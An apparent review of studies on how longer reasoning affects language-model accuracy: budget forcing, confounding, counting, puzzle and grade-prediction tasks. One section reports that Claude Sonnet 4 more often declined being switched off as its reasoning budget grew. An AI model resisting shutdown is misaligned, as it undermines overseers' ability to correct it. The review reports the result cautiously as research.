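Giving every question the same reasoning budget removes confounding by difficulty, because hard questions no longer get longer traces than easy ones. Extending a finished trace also removes most of the confounding from differences between runs. The longer version begins with the same text as the shorter one, so both share any bad start.

Muennighoff and colleagues compared forced and natural lengths using the same model and the same 30 AIME problems. For the natural lengths, they sampled repeatedly until every trace was below a chosen limit, which took an average of 655 attempts per trace at the strictest limit. Accuracy fell as they allowed longer traces, with an average slope of −35 on the study's scale. When they forced the lengths through budget forcing, accuracy rose with length, with an average slope of +15.

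Both comparisons use the same questions, so difficulty can't explain why their results have opposite signs. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the short natural traces came from runs that were on the right track from the start. This run-level confounding made longer reasoning look harmful in a model that did better with a larger forced budget.

Difficulty confounding can return if researchers drop finished traces from the average. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, let models reason naturally on MATH-500 and, every 512 tokens, made a copy of the trace give an answer while the original continued. Accuracy among the traces still running fell as the token count rose. They split the change between an earlier budget T and a later one T′ into two parts:

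change in accuracy = change from T to T′ among traces still running at T′ + (accuracy at T of traces still running at T′ − accuracy at T of all traces still running at T)

The part before the plus sign follows the same traces over time, and the part in brackets reflects which traces have dropped out. For the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model, accuracy among unfinished traces fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The traces that kept going improved by 8.5 points, but losing the traces that had finished, mostly with right answers, lowered the average by 16.8. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the traces that kept going improved by 20.0 points, and losing the finished ones lowered the average by 24.4.

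So further reasoning improved these models' answers, on average, up to the point where they stopped on their own. Budget forcing tests the effect of reasoning past that point.

### Three times the natural length, and forty times

In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) extended traces much further than the *s1* experiments did. They tested three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters, on GSM8K, MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME. They added "Wait" whenever a model tried to stop, limited only by the model's maximum of about 32,000 tokens.

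Accuracy rose and then fell in all nine combinations of model and test. The table gives two results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with the average number of reasoning tokens in brackets.

| | Natural stop | Moderate extension | Longest extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.2% (385) | 87.3% (1,100) | 70.3% (15,980) |
| MATH-500 | 83.2% (2,657) | about 84.7% (4,983) | 78.3% (16,109) |

On GSM8K, roughly tripling the length of the traces raised accuracy by 5 points, but extending them to about 42 times their natural length left accuracy 12 points below its original level. With 1,320 questions, both changes are well beyond sampling noise. Because the questions were the same at every length, this is much better evidence of harm than any correlation between natural length and accuracy.

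However, few developers would make a model write 16,000 tokens about a grade-school problem it had finished in 385. The MATH-500 traces reached almost the same length, but that was only six times their natural length, and accuracy fell by 5 points instead of 12. Two tests aren't enough to establish a rule, but the harm may depend more on how far a model goes past its own stopping point than on the total number of tokens.

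One of Ghosal and colleagues' examples is a word problem about the profit from renovating a house. The model correctly answers $70,000 when it stops on its own and again after about 5,000 tokens, but after 12,000 tokens it answers −$10,000.

Some of the fall could still come from how answers are scored. Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano (2025), in *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling*, used the same three models with up to three extensions and a limit of 9,216 tokens. When they counted only answers in the required format, "Wait" lowered the smallest model's accuracy on a cleaned-up GSM8K from 66.0% to 62.9%. When a language model also checked the badly formatted answers, "Wait" raised accuracy from 78.1% to 80.1%. The model found slightly more correct answers with the extensions, but put fewer of them in the required format.

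With the more lenient scoring, "Wait" raised average accuracy in all 15 combinations of model and test, by under 0.1 to 6.5 points. This agrees with the early gains Ghosal and colleagues found. The 9,216-token limit excluded the extreme lengths at which they found the largest losses.

### Forcing an exact number of tokens

In another version of the experiment, Ghosal and colleagues set an exact budget for every trace, from 256 to 16,384 tokens. They added "Wait" until the trace reached the budget and then made the model answer at once. Accuracy declined as the budget grew. At 16,000 tokens, splitting the budget among several independent traces and taking a majority vote beat the exact-budget method by about 47 points and the unrestricted "Wait" method by about 22. The exact-budget method was therefore about 25 points less accurate than the unrestricted method at a similar average length.

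Stopping a trace at an exact token count can interrupt it in the middle of a thought. In one example, the model has to simplify √242. With 256 tokens, it correctly answers 11√2. With 2,048 tokens, it finds 11√2 again, starts to doubt it, and is rewriting 242 as a product when it reaches the limit just after "2 ×". Its final answer is 2. The extra tokens gave the model time to doubt a correct answer, but the error may have come from where the trace stopped.

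At 90 points where the 1.5-billion-parameter model had a correct answer, Zhou, Rong and Lin inserted a sentence that began with "Wait" and presented a specific wrong answer as correct. When the model had to answer immediately, it was right only 32% of the time, but when it could continue reasoning, it ended up right 94% of the time, about as often as without the insertion. An answer forced soon after a "Wait" may therefore reflect a doubt that the model would have resolved.

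### The variance explanation

Ghosal and colleagues explain the rise and fall by the spread of a model's answers. They suppose that the answers follow a bell curve with mean m and variance s², and that the reward for an answer follows another bell curve with centre c and variance w². The expected reward is then:

expected reward = 1 / √(2π(w² + s²)) × exp(−(c − m)² / (2(w² + s²)))

They propose that longer reasoning increases s², the spread of the model's answers. If the model's typical answer, m, is far from the correct answer, c, more spread at first brings more answers close to c, which raises the reward. Too much spread leaves fewer answers close to c, and the reward falls. The reward peaks when w² + s² = (c − m)², where its derivative with respect to s² is zero.

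For example, if c − m = 3 and w = 1, the expected reward rises from 0.030 at s² = 1 to a peak of 0.081 at s² = 8, then falls to 0.038 at s² = 99, while the typical answer stays just as wrong. Ghosal and colleagues therefore call the early gains from longer reasoning an illusion.

The formula shows that accuracy could rise and fall in this way without better reasoning. But by keeping m fixed, it assumes that more thinking doesn't improve the model's typical answer, which is the point in dispute. A model that finds and corrects a mistake moves its typical answer towards the right one. The formula also gives partial credit for near misses, whereas a GSM8K answer is either right or wrong.

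More randomness probably doesn't explain the early gain on GSM8K. The model already got 82.2% of the questions right, and the formula predicts that more spread can only lower accuracy where the model's typical answer is right. To reach 87.3%, at least 29% of the wrong answers would have to become right, even if no right answer was lost. Scattered guesses at numerical answers would rarely be right that often, so a simpler explanation is that the model corrected some of its mistakes.

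The explanation is more plausible for the later fall. Ghosal and colleagues sampled several answers after each "Wait" and measured their entropy, which is higher when the answers vary more. On GSM8K, entropy rose from 0.23 when the model stopped on its own to 2.79 at about 6,100 tokens. But on MATH-500, it reached 3.0 while 78.3% of answers were still right. If the entropy reflected only the final answers, the wrong answers to each question would have to be spread over more than a thousand values. So the measure probably also includes differences in wording, which don't affect accuracy.

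### Counting answers that flip

In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) tracked individual answers as the thinking budget grew. They used budget forcing on s1-32B and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, with 32 budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. They tested the models mainly on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME, and also on MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond.

| Budget in tokens | DeepSeek-R1 32B on AIME | s1-32B on AIME |
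|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% | 24.8% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 41.8% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 47.1% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 47.6% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 45.8% |

On AIME, both models' accuracy peaked at 12,000 tokens and then fell by 1 to 2 points. The test has 60 problems, each worth 1.7 points, so the decline is about half a problem for the DeepSeek model and one problem for s1-32B. On GPQA-Diamond, the DeepSeek model fell from 55.6% at 10,000 tokens to 53.1% at 16,000, or by about five questions out of 198.

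A positive flip is a change from a wrong answer to a right one between one token budget and the next, and a negative flip is the reverse. Zhou, Ling and colleagues report that on AIME, negative flips outnumber positive ones from about 7,000 tokens for the DeepSeek model and from about 5,000 for s1-32B. They conclude that extended thinking becomes harmful on average at those points.

The published counts don't support this. The table of flips for the DeepSeek model is supposed to count every flip from a given budget up to 16,000 tokens, so positive flips minus negative flips, divided by 60, should equal the change in accuracy over that range. From 8,000 tokens, the table has 43 positive and 61 negative flips, which implies a fall of 30 points, but accuracy rose by 1.1 points. From 1,000 tokens, it has 142 positive and 31 negative flips, which implies an impossible rise of 185 points. The crossover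 near 7,000 tokens is therefore unreliable. In the accuracy figures, the turning point is closer to 12,000.

The results by difficulty are more believable because the accuracy peak and the point where negative flips overtake positive ones both come at larger budgets on harder problems. On MATH-500, accuracy peaked at about 1,000 tokens on the easiest problems and 7,500 on the hardest. Negative flips began to outnumber positive ones at about 2,000 tokens on the two easiest levels and 8,000 on the hardest. Models usually stop sooner on easy problems, so a given budget takes them further past their natural stopping point than it does on hard ones.

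Zhou, Ling and colleagues also read 80 negative flips. In 54, the model explicitly reconsidered a right answer and rejected it. In 16, it tried another method and made a mistake, and in the remaining 10 the text became repetitive or unfocused. These cases don't establish how often models abandon right answers.

To check that forcing was not responsible, Zhou, Ling and colleagues looked at traces that the DeepSeek model had ended on its own. Accuracy fell from 71.9% for traces under 4,000 tokens to 44.7% for those over 12,000. But the long traces came mostly from harder questions, which could explain the decline.

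### Separate curves for cutting and extending

A 2,000-token budget extends a model's reasoning on a problem where it would naturally use 500 tokens and cuts it short on one where it would use 8,000. A curve of average accuracy against budget combines both effects, as this invented example with equal numbers of easy and hard problems shows.

| Budget in tokens | Easy problems (natural length 500) | Hard problems (natural length 8,000) | Average |
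|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95% | 10% | 52.5% |
| 2,000 | 92% | 30% | 61% |
| 8,000 | 85% | 60% | 72.5% |
| 16,000 | 78% | 55% | 66.5% |

Every extension of a model's thinking beyond its natural length lowers accuracy. Average accuracy still rises until 8,000 tokens, but only because larger budgets let the model finish the hard problems.

Much of the rise in *When More Thinking Hurts* probably has this cause. When Hassid and colleagues let their R1-32B model stop on its own on competition mathematics, its traces averaged about 11,200 tokens, so most budgets below 12,000 tokens would have cut many AIME traces short. Only the last part of the curve mainly tests the effect of making the model think past its own stopping point, and accuracy changed by about 1 or 2 points there.

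Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, tested the effect of limiting a model's thinking separately from the effect of forcing it to continue. The tests used the 2024 AIME and five models: s1-32B, DeepSeek-V3, two Qwen2.5 models and a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Tighter limits lowered accuracy in all four models that obeyed them, including the two Qwen2.5 models, which were not trained on long reasoning traces. Any model will appear to improve with more thinking if the tighter limits stop it before it has finished.

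Adding "Wait" had much less effect. In repeated runs of the four models other than s1-32B, two extensions raised average accuracy by 0 to 3.3 points. After one extension, 70% to 99% of answers stayed the same, and DeepSeek-V3 often repeated its whole response word for word. s1-32B's accuracy stayed fairly steady for the first four extensions, then fluctuated because its answer to a single problem kept changing. Wu concludes that the apparent scaling in *s1* comes mainly, and perhaps entirely, from cutting traces short.

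Cutting reasoning short also doesn't always work. The distilled model in Wu's study kept reasoning when told to answer, so Wu left it out of that test. *Analysis of Spurious CoT Termination* (2026) found that inserting the end marker early can fail to stop four reasoning models, which then continue reasoning in the part of the output meant for the answer. When this happens, the model reasons more than its set budget indicates.

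A tight token limit can also make forcing a model to keep thinking look far more harmful than it is. Zavidnyi and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3.5-4B with a 4,000-token limit, then deleted its answers and added "Wait" up to four times. With a 64,000-token limit, accuracy did not change on AIME and rose by 2.7 points on GPQA-Diamond and 5.0 on a coding test. With a 4,000-token limit, it fell by 36.1 points on AIME, 51.0 on GPQA-Diamond and 5.1 on the coding test, probably because the model often reached the limit before giving a new answer to replace the deleted one.

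### Going past the model's own stopping point

Budget forcing makes a model continue after it has reached a conclusion, whereas a long natural trace usually means that the model was still working toward one or checking it. In natural traces, "wait" also tends to appear where the model has noticed a possible problem, while budget forcing adds it regardless. The 12-point loss on GSM8K thus comes from repeatedly telling a model to reconsider finished work. It doesn't predict what would happen if a developer raised the maximum length and let the model decide when to stop.

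Accuracy falls much less when a model is left to continue in its own way after finding a right answer. Zhou, Rong and Lin sampled four natural continuations from each of 379 points at which the 1.5-billion-parameter model had a correct answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 3.6 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 2.2 to 5.2. All four continuations kept the right answer at 348 of the 379 points, and a few problems accounted for most of the losses.

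Because the model was right at all 379 points, continuing could only lower its accuracy. In practice, nobody knows which answers are right, and continuing can also correct wrong ones. In *VERS* (2026), a model reasoned on 387 questions until it had given the same answer four times in a row. Making it stop there and write its answer gave 49.4% accuracy, while letting it think normally for about 2,400 more tokens gave 53.2%. Stopping lowered accuracy most, compared with continuing, where the repeated answer was wrong.

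Zhou, Rong and Lin found that even perfect stopping would have raised their models' accuracy only slightly. When they used the right answers to stop every trace at its best checkpoint, accuracy rose by 1.8 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.5 points for the 7-billion-parameter one. Real stopping rules can't use the right answers, and none that the researchers tested improved accuracy while saving tokens.

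Forcing a model to keep thinking can also help when something has made it stop too soon. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), a long input led two models to write shorter traces on olympiad problems and to check their work less. When the researchers added an instruction to the end of those traces to check everything again, both models became more accurate. Accuracy rose more when the researchers removed the long input before the models continued the same traces.

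## Natural and requested reasoning length on the same tasks

An experimenter can also lengthen a trace by asking for more reasoning, without blocking the end marker or adding "Wait". Gema and colleagues compared traces of requested length with traces of natural length on the same tasks. They built most of these tasks to make longer reasoning fail. They tested nine models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4; OpenAI's o3-mini, o4-mini and o3; and the open models Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. They used a compressed copy of DeepSeek-R1, which may behave slightly differently from the original.

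If extra reasoning by itself lowers accuracy, accuracy should fall whether the extra length is natural or requested. A decline that appears only with natural length is more likely to come from other differences between runs.

### Two ways to vary the length

To request a reasoning length, the researchers set a budget of up to 16,384 tokens and told the model in the prompt that it must use them all. The prompt also included a phrase such as "think harder" or "ultrathink". For a budget of zero, they switched off Claude's thinking mode and gave the open models an empty reasoning section. OpenAI's models have no such option, so the researchers ran them at their built-in low, medium and high effort settings. Every model answered each question three times per budget, and each point on the curves is the average over all questions with the same request.

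To measure natural reasoning length, Gema and colleagues prompted the model to work step by step and didn't mention a budget. They sampled five traces per question, ranked them from shortest to longest and averaged the accuracy at each rank. Su and colleagues used a similar method with ten traces per question.

Every requested budget and every rank covers the same questions, so harder questions getting longer traces can't explain a decline in either comparison.

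The researchers also drew a separate curve for each version of a task, such as one for each number of distracting sentences in the prompt. Adding these sentences made Claude's traces longer and its answers worse, although the underlying question stayed just as simple. Pooling the versions would have brought back confounding by difficulty, because the number of distractions affected both trace length and accuracy.

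### Comparing by the budget requested

The errors may come from confusion rather than length. Even when two runs get the same request, the one in which the model becomes confused will probably be longer and more likely to be wrong. This run-level confounding affects the natural-length comparison, because a confused run tends to be among the longest of the five.

Gema and colleagues grouped the requested-length traces by the budget in the prompt, so a confused run that writes three times as much as the others stays in its group. Such runs would affect this comparison too if the traces were sorted by the number of tokens used, but that number determines only where each group's average sits along the horizontal axis.

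This invented example shows why the grouping matters. A model answers 100 times under each request. Clear runs are right 95% of the time and confused runs 50%. Under the same request, confused runs are always longer than clear ones.

| | Small budget | Large budget, same amount of confusion | Large budget, more confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear runs | 76 of 80 right | 76 of 80 right | 57 of 60 right |
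| Confused runs | 10 of 20 right | 10 of 20 right | 20 of 40 right |
| All runs | 86% | 86% | 77% |

If the small-budget runs were sorted by length, the long ones would score 45 points lower despite having the same budget. Comparing the first two columns by requested budget correctly shows no effect. In the last column, asking for more reasoning makes the model confused more often, which lowers its score by 9 points. The comparison by requested budget includes this loss, as it should, because confusion is a mediator in that case.

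Medical researchers follow the same rule when they group patients in a trial by the treatment they were assigned, even if some skipped their pills. Patients who skip pills may differ in health from those who take them, just as runs that use more tokens may differ from those that use fewer.

### Counting two objects

In the simplest task, the model has to say how many things it has. In Gema and colleagues' example, it has an apple and an orange, and a friend's riddle includes a 61% probability that they are a Red Delicious and a Navel. The answer to every question in the set, including this one, is 2. Each question contains one to five distractions, which are either numerical statements like the 61% probability or pieces of Python code.

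The table gives the results for the three models that the paper discusses most.

| | Requested length | Natural length |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers, Claude Opus 4 | Near 100% to 85–90% | Near 100% to 85–90% |
| Numbers, DeepSeek-R1 | No clear trend | 70% to 30% with five distractions |
| Numbers, o3 | Near 100% throughout | Small decline, above 92% throughout |
| Code, Claude Opus 4 | Near 100% to about 80% | Smaller decline |
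| Code, DeepSeek-R1 | No significant change | No significant change |
| Code, o3 | Rises | Rises with one distraction, unclear with more |

Claude Opus 4's decline under requested budgets is the best evidence in the study that longer reasoning can lower accuracy. The questions are identical at every budget, and a run stays in its requested budget group even if the model gets confused. With 500 questions for each number of distractions, a fall of 10 to 15 points is well beyond sampling noise. The other two Claude models also declined on the numerical version. On the code version, Opus 4 lost more accuracy under requested budgets than at natural lengths. Run-level confounding would produce the opposite pattern.

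The requested-length curves start with thinking switched off, so part of the fall from near 100% could come from switching it on rather than from making it longer. For the numerical questions, switching thinking on is less likely to explain the whole fall, because in the natural-length results thinking was on for all five traces and Opus 4's accuracy still started near 100%.

Switching off thinking also doesn't stop a model from reasoning in its answer. One question asks how many games there are, given a board game and a video game. It adds a 13% chance that they are imported, a 61% chance that a particular person gave them, and a friend's opinion that the total is probably even and probably no more than 38. With thinking off, Opus 4 listed these extra details in its answer, set them aside and answered 2.

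With a budget of 16,384 tokens, the model repeatedly noticed that the question might just describe two games. It returned to the percentages each time, and finally multiplied 13 by 2 to get 26, which is even and below 38. Gema and colleagues saw the same pattern in other traces, where the model considers the simple answer but goes back to the distractions. They add that trying to use all the information in a prompt can be a good habit. The question is also strange, because someone with two games doesn't need to be told that they probably have fewer than 39. Some of the decline may occur because a model has more time to look for a hidden meaning that the question seems to suggest.

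### DeepSeek-R1's 40-point gap

On the numerical questions with five distractions, DeepSeek-R1 was right 70% of the time in its shortest natural traces and 30% in its longest. Asking it for more reasoning produced no comparable decline.

Run-level confounding could produce a gap of that size even if length had no effect on accuracy. Suppose the model gets confused in half of all runs, confused runs are always longer than clear ones, and clear runs are right 70% of the time and confused ones 30%. The longest of five traces is then almost always confused and the shortest almost always clear, so the longest is right 31% of the time and the shortest 69%. If asking for more reasoning did not change how often the model got confused, accuracy would stay at 50% for every reasoning budget.

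These assumptions are invented to fit the result, so they show only that confounding could explain it on its own. The requested budgets may also have produced a different range of lengths than the natural traces did. Reasoning could still have hurt DeepSeek-R1 on this task in another way. Gema and colleagues report that every model was nearly perfect with little or no reasoning, whereas even DeepSeek-R1's shortest natural traces were wrong 30% of the time.

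For Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B, too, accuracy on the numerical questions fell with longer reasoning only at natural lengths. With requested budgets, both models improved between no reasoning and a little, then levelled off. Someone with only the natural traces would have concluded that longer reasoning makes all three open models less accurate on these questions.

### Distractions that look like part of the problem

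Longer reasoning seems to reduce accuracy on these tasks mainly when the irrelevant material looks like something to calculate with. When Gema and colleagues replaced the numbers and code with remarks about AI alignment, cognitive biases or the philosophy of perception, accuracy fell by at most about 2 points.

They also disguised trivial questions as famous puzzles. One gives the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, as in the birthday paradox, but asks how many rooms there are. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 became less accurate with longer reasoning in both comparisons. The models often began their reasoning traces by naming the famous puzzle, then applied its complicated solution.

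Under requested reasoning budgets, adding distractions to these disguised questions tended to raise accuracy, most clearly for o3. Gema and colleagues suggest that the distractions made the famous puzzle harder to recognise, which fits their explanation that models go wrong by applying a memorised method. They couldn't check this directly for o3 because OpenAI doesn't release the model's reasoning traces.

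### Logic puzzles

Zebra puzzles give clues about several people in a row and ask, for example, which position the supporter of a certain football team is in. Gema and colleagues took 200 of them from an existing benchmark, with grids from 5 × 5 to 8 × 8. All nine models were less accurate on their longest natural traces than on their shortest. But as the requested budget grew, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini became more accurate, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and then recovered.

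The paper suggests that a set budget may keep a model from exploring without direction. Its comparison of the shortest and longest natural traces also points to run-level confounding. In the shortest traces, the model worked through the clues systematically, while in the longest it tested many hypotheses and doubted earlier deductions, particularly when trying to resolve contradictions. The clues in these puzzles are consistent, so unless the model is deliberately testing a guess, a contradiction means it has already made a mistake, and the long search that follows is a result of that mistake.

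In one example, a model solved an 8 × 8 puzzle correctly in 6,205 tokens and got the same puzzle wrong in 21,774. The longer trace repeatedly reached conflicting deductions, at one point treated a link as doubtful even though the clues directly supported it, and ended with a position that didn't fit. Stopping the longer run at 6,205 tokens would not necessarily have produced the right answer.

The two comparisons also cover different lengths. Gema and colleagues estimate that filling in a grid takes at least 2,500 tokens for the smallest puzzles and 6,400 for the largest, at about 100 tokens per deduction. A model that obeyed a request for 1,024 tokens would often have too few to finish, so its accuracy should rise at first as the budget grows. The two Claude 4 models also wrote longer traces without a requested budget than with one. Some of the decline at natural lengths could therefore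 be a real effect of reasoning for longer than the models did when given a budget.

The puzzle results are also noisier than the counting results. If the 200 puzzles were split evenly among the four grid sizes, each point on a requested-length curve would be based on 150 answers, three for each of 50 puzzles. If those answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval at 50% accuracy would be about ±8 percentage points. But answers to the same puzzle are not independent, and if all three always agreed, the interval would be about ±14 points.

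### Predicting students' grades

In another task, a model predicts a student's grade on a scale of 0 to 10 from facts such as hours of study, sleep and exercise. The data come from a real survey, in which study time correlates most strongly with grades (0.73).

For one student with a grade of 7.3, Claude Opus 4 predicted 7.2 with thinking off, 6.7 with a thinking budget of 1,024 tokens and 5 with a budget of 16,384. The student studied 6.2 hours a day but also reported 9 hours of exercise and 6.4 hours of sleep. In both reasoning traces, the model treated the exercise and lack of sleep as reasons to lower its prediction, and it gave them much more weight in the longer trace.

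The correlations over the whole test show the same shift away from study time.

| Correlation with | Actual grades | Opus 4, thinking off | Opus 4, smallest budget | Opus 4, largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study hours | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Sleep hours | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Actual grades | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

Most of this shift happened as soon as thinking was turned on, although Gema and colleagues describe it as getting progressively worse with extended reasoning. Going from no thinking to the smallest budget accounts for about 60% of the total fall in the correlation with study hours and about 85% of the rise in the correlation with sleep. From the second-smallest budget upwards, the correlation between predicted and actual grades stayed between 0.13 and 0.15. By this measure, turning thinking on reduced accuracy more than extending it did, although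 longer thinking could still have made the predictions less accurate in other ways, such as by making them too low overall.

Including examples in the prompt largely fixed the problem. When the prompt listed 16 other students with their grades, the correlation between Opus 4's predictions and the actual grades was 0.64 with thinking off and 0.62 at the largest budget. Its predictions also followed study hours closely at every budget. In the traces, the model looked for the most similar student among the examples and adjusted that student's grade. The harm from longer reasoning therefore depends on what information the model has. Without examples, it had no data about how grades relate to habits and could rely only on plausible assumptions about tired students.

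In a variation on this task that uses Simpson's paradox, Gema and colleagues altered the data so that more study time went with higher grades overall but lower grades within each group of students. Models given examples from the wrong group made large errors, and the errors stayed about the same size as reasoning grew from 100 to 20,000 tokens.

### Conflicts between the paper's summaries

The paper summarises each combination of model and task with a symbol. A result counts as a decline only if the confidence intervals do not overlap and either accuracy falls by more than 2 points or the error in predicted grades grows by more than 0.05 of a grade point. The threshold for grades is low.

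The paper's descriptions of the same results sometimes conflict, so a downward arrow alone doesn't establish that accuracy fell. For grade prediction with requested budgets, one passage lists Claude Sonnet 4 among the models with noisy or flat results, while another reports a decline for every Claude model. For the zebra puzzles with requested budgets, the main text reports a pronounced decline for DeepSeek-R1, but an appendix describes the same result as flat to noisy. A caption reports a decline for o3, but the text says the drops are within the confidence intervals, which would not meet the paper's own standard.

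The introduction states that all models got worse with extended reasoning on the logic puzzles. This is true for natural lengths, where run-level confounding is a serious problem, but not for requested budgets, under which some models improved. The Claude models' declines on the numerical counting questions are better supported, because the descriptions of them agree and they appear with both natural lengths and requested budgets.

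### Questions about being switched off

Gema and colleagues also gave the models multiple-choice questions about behaviour that might matter for AI safety, which don't test accuracy in the usual sense. On 953 questions about being switched off, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47% as the requested budget grew. The share rose from 72% to 76% for o3 and stayed at 71% to 72% for DeepSeek-R1.

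A 13-point change over this many questions is too large to be sampling noise. However, the researchers focused on this set because it had the clearest trends among 15 sets of questions, and most of the other results were flat or noisy. The change is in which answer Claude Sonnet 4 selects after writing more about its own preferences. Its traces often included doubts about whether those preferences were real, and the test doesn't measure whether the model would act to avoid being switched off.

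### No decline on ordinary arithmetic

Gema and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 on GSM8K, two similar sets of arithmetic word problems, and a version of GSM8K with irrelevant sentences added. On all four sets, accuracy barely changed when the models were asked to reason for longer. The sentences added to GSM8K are simple facts that resemble the problem, whereas the irrelevant sentences in the counting task resemble difficult mathematics.

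This is compatible with the accuracy loss that Ghosal and colleagues found on GSM8K at nearly 16,000 tokens, because models often don't reason at length on easy problems when asked to. In this experiment, they wrote fewer than 1,000 reasoning tokens on the arithmetic problems, even when the prompt asked for far more.

Gema and colleagues also tried nine tasks on which larger models had once done worse than smaller ones. Most models' accuracy stayed level or rose with more reasoning. The exception was a task that tests whether a model can avoid completing a familiar phrase in the usual way. Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate on this task when its thinking was switched on, but did not get worse as it reasoned for longer. As with the grades, comparing only no thinking with long thinking would have wrongly suggested a trend with reasoning length.

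The counting task therefore doesn't show how often longer reasoning lowers accuracy in ordinary use. The researchers looked for conditions that produce a decline after existing tests had not shown one, and they acknowledge that most of their tasks are artificial.

### What a request changes besides length

Comparing by requested budget gives a sound estimate of what happens when someone changes the request. It measures the effect of length only if the request affects accuracy through length alone. In that case, the effect per 1,000 tokens would be:

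effect per 1,000 tokens = change in accuracy / change in average length in thousands of tokens

If accuracy fell by 10 points while the average trace grew by 5,000 tokens, the effect would be −2 points per 1,000 tokens. But instructing a model to "ultrathink" and use every token may also suggest that the question is difficult or contains a trick. That suggestion alone could lead a model to look for hidden calculations in a question about an apple and an orange.

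Gema and colleagues tested a gentler wording, in which they gave the model a reasoning budget but said it didn't have to use the whole amount. Accuracy still declined for all three Claude models on the numerical counting questions. It also declined at natural lengths, when the prompt didn't include a budget, so the insistent wording can't be the only cause.

The prompt's wording mattered more on other tasks. On the zebra puzzles, o3-mini and o4-mini became more accurate with more reasoning when the prompt required it, but less accurate when the budget was optional. Noise may account for some of this reversal, but a result that changes direction with the prompt's wording is poor evidence about the effect of reasoning length.

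Requested and actual reasoning length are only modestly linked. Every model wrote more when prompted to, but not in proportion to the length requested, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote far more than the Claude and OpenAI models in response to the same prompt. If a model's reasoning barely lengthens, its accuracy will stay level even if much longer reasoning would have harmed it. Level accuracy is therefore convincing evidence that longer reasoning does no harm only if the traces became much longer.

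Changing a built-in effort setting avoids rewording the prompt. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) compared low, medium and high effort settings for GPT-5 and four other OpenAI models, and low and high settings for Grok-3 mini. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill and Qwen3 models, it added "Wait" instead. It kept each model's other settings the same, so it also compares assigned amounts of reasoning, but on questions that depend on factual knowledge.

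No one appears to have published a rerun of Gema and colleagues' tasks on models released in 2026. Their project page demonstrates the original results but has nothing for newer models. All nine models they tested date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so it is unknown whether longer reasoning would still lead a current model to miscount two pieces of fruit. The questions are public, so repeating the requested-budget comparison would need only a new set of runs.

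## Thinking budgets in tests of language and social understanding

Three studies from 2026 varied how much models reasoned on tasks outside mathematics: inferring what a character in a story believes, inferring what a speaker means, and following instructions such as "use no commas". They used token limits, as well as the effort settings and the switches that turn thinking on or off that developers build into their models.

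### Beliefs about other people's beliefs

In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. In HiToM, the hardest of the three benchmarks they used, characters move an object and leave the room at different times. A zero-order question asks where the object really is, a first-order question asks where Anna thinks it is, and a second-order question asks where Ben thinks Anna thinks it is. HiToM's questions go up to fourth order. ToMATO, which uses conversations, stops at second order, and ToMBench covers many kinds of mental state at first order.

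On HiToM, DeepSeek-R1's correct answers came in short responses, and most of its wrong ones came in responses of about 8,000 to 10,000 characters. Difficulty must explain some of this, because R1's accuracy fell from 98.8% on zero-order questions to 19.6% on fourth-order ones, and long wrong responses became more common as the order rose. On ToMATO, wrong responses were also longer than correct ones, but by a smaller margin.

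Gong and colleagues then varied o3's reasoning effort directly. The OpenAI model answered 83.8% of HiToM questions correctly at its lowest effort setting and 69.3% at its highest. The questions were the same at both settings, and with 240 of them at each order, a 14.5-point fall is too large to be sampling noise. On ToMATO and ToMBench, the effort setting made almost no difference to accuracy.

For the open models, the researchers ended the reasoning at a token limit and made the models answer. A 1,500-token limit raised Qwen3-8B's HiToM score from 48.1% to 70.6%. On ToMATO, a 1,000-token limit raised Qwen3-32B's score only from 71.4% to 72.8%.

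The natural-length and controlled evidence both link long reasoning to errors on HiToM, and both show a much weaker link on the easier benchmarks. But the study's token cap could have produced much of this agreement. The researchers limited each model's output to 2,048 tokens wherever they could adjust the setting. That is about 1,500 words, or 8,000 to 9,000 characters, and R1's wrong answers cluster around that length. Responses that reached the cap would usually count as wrong, and the researchers don't report how many there were.

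The 2,048-token cap could also explain why limiting tokens helped. If many of Qwen3-8B's ordinary responses hit the cap before reaching an answer, stopping the reasoning at 1,500 tokens would raise the score simply by making the model answer, as in *Budget Internalization*. Qwen3-32B did best on HiToM with a limit of 2,000 tokens, which is so close to the cap that any gain over its ordinary runs could hardly come from reasoning less.

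The o3 result is harder to judge because it is unclear whether a 2,048-token output cap applied. OpenAI's output limits count hidden reasoning as well as the visible answer, so that cap would cut off more runs at high effort than at low effort, mostly on the hardest questions. The fall in accuracy would then be weak evidence about the quality of o3's reasoning, but without the cap it would be one of the larger losses from extra reasoning measured on an existing benchmark. Running o3 again with a much higher limit would show whether the cap caused the fall.

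Some reasoning does seem to help on HiToM. When Gong and colleagues told models that weren't using long reasoning to work step by step, DeepSeek-V3's score rose from 66.5% to 72.3%, and Qwen3-32B's score with thinking switched off rose from 52.5% to 64.7%.

### How models read "some" and "or"

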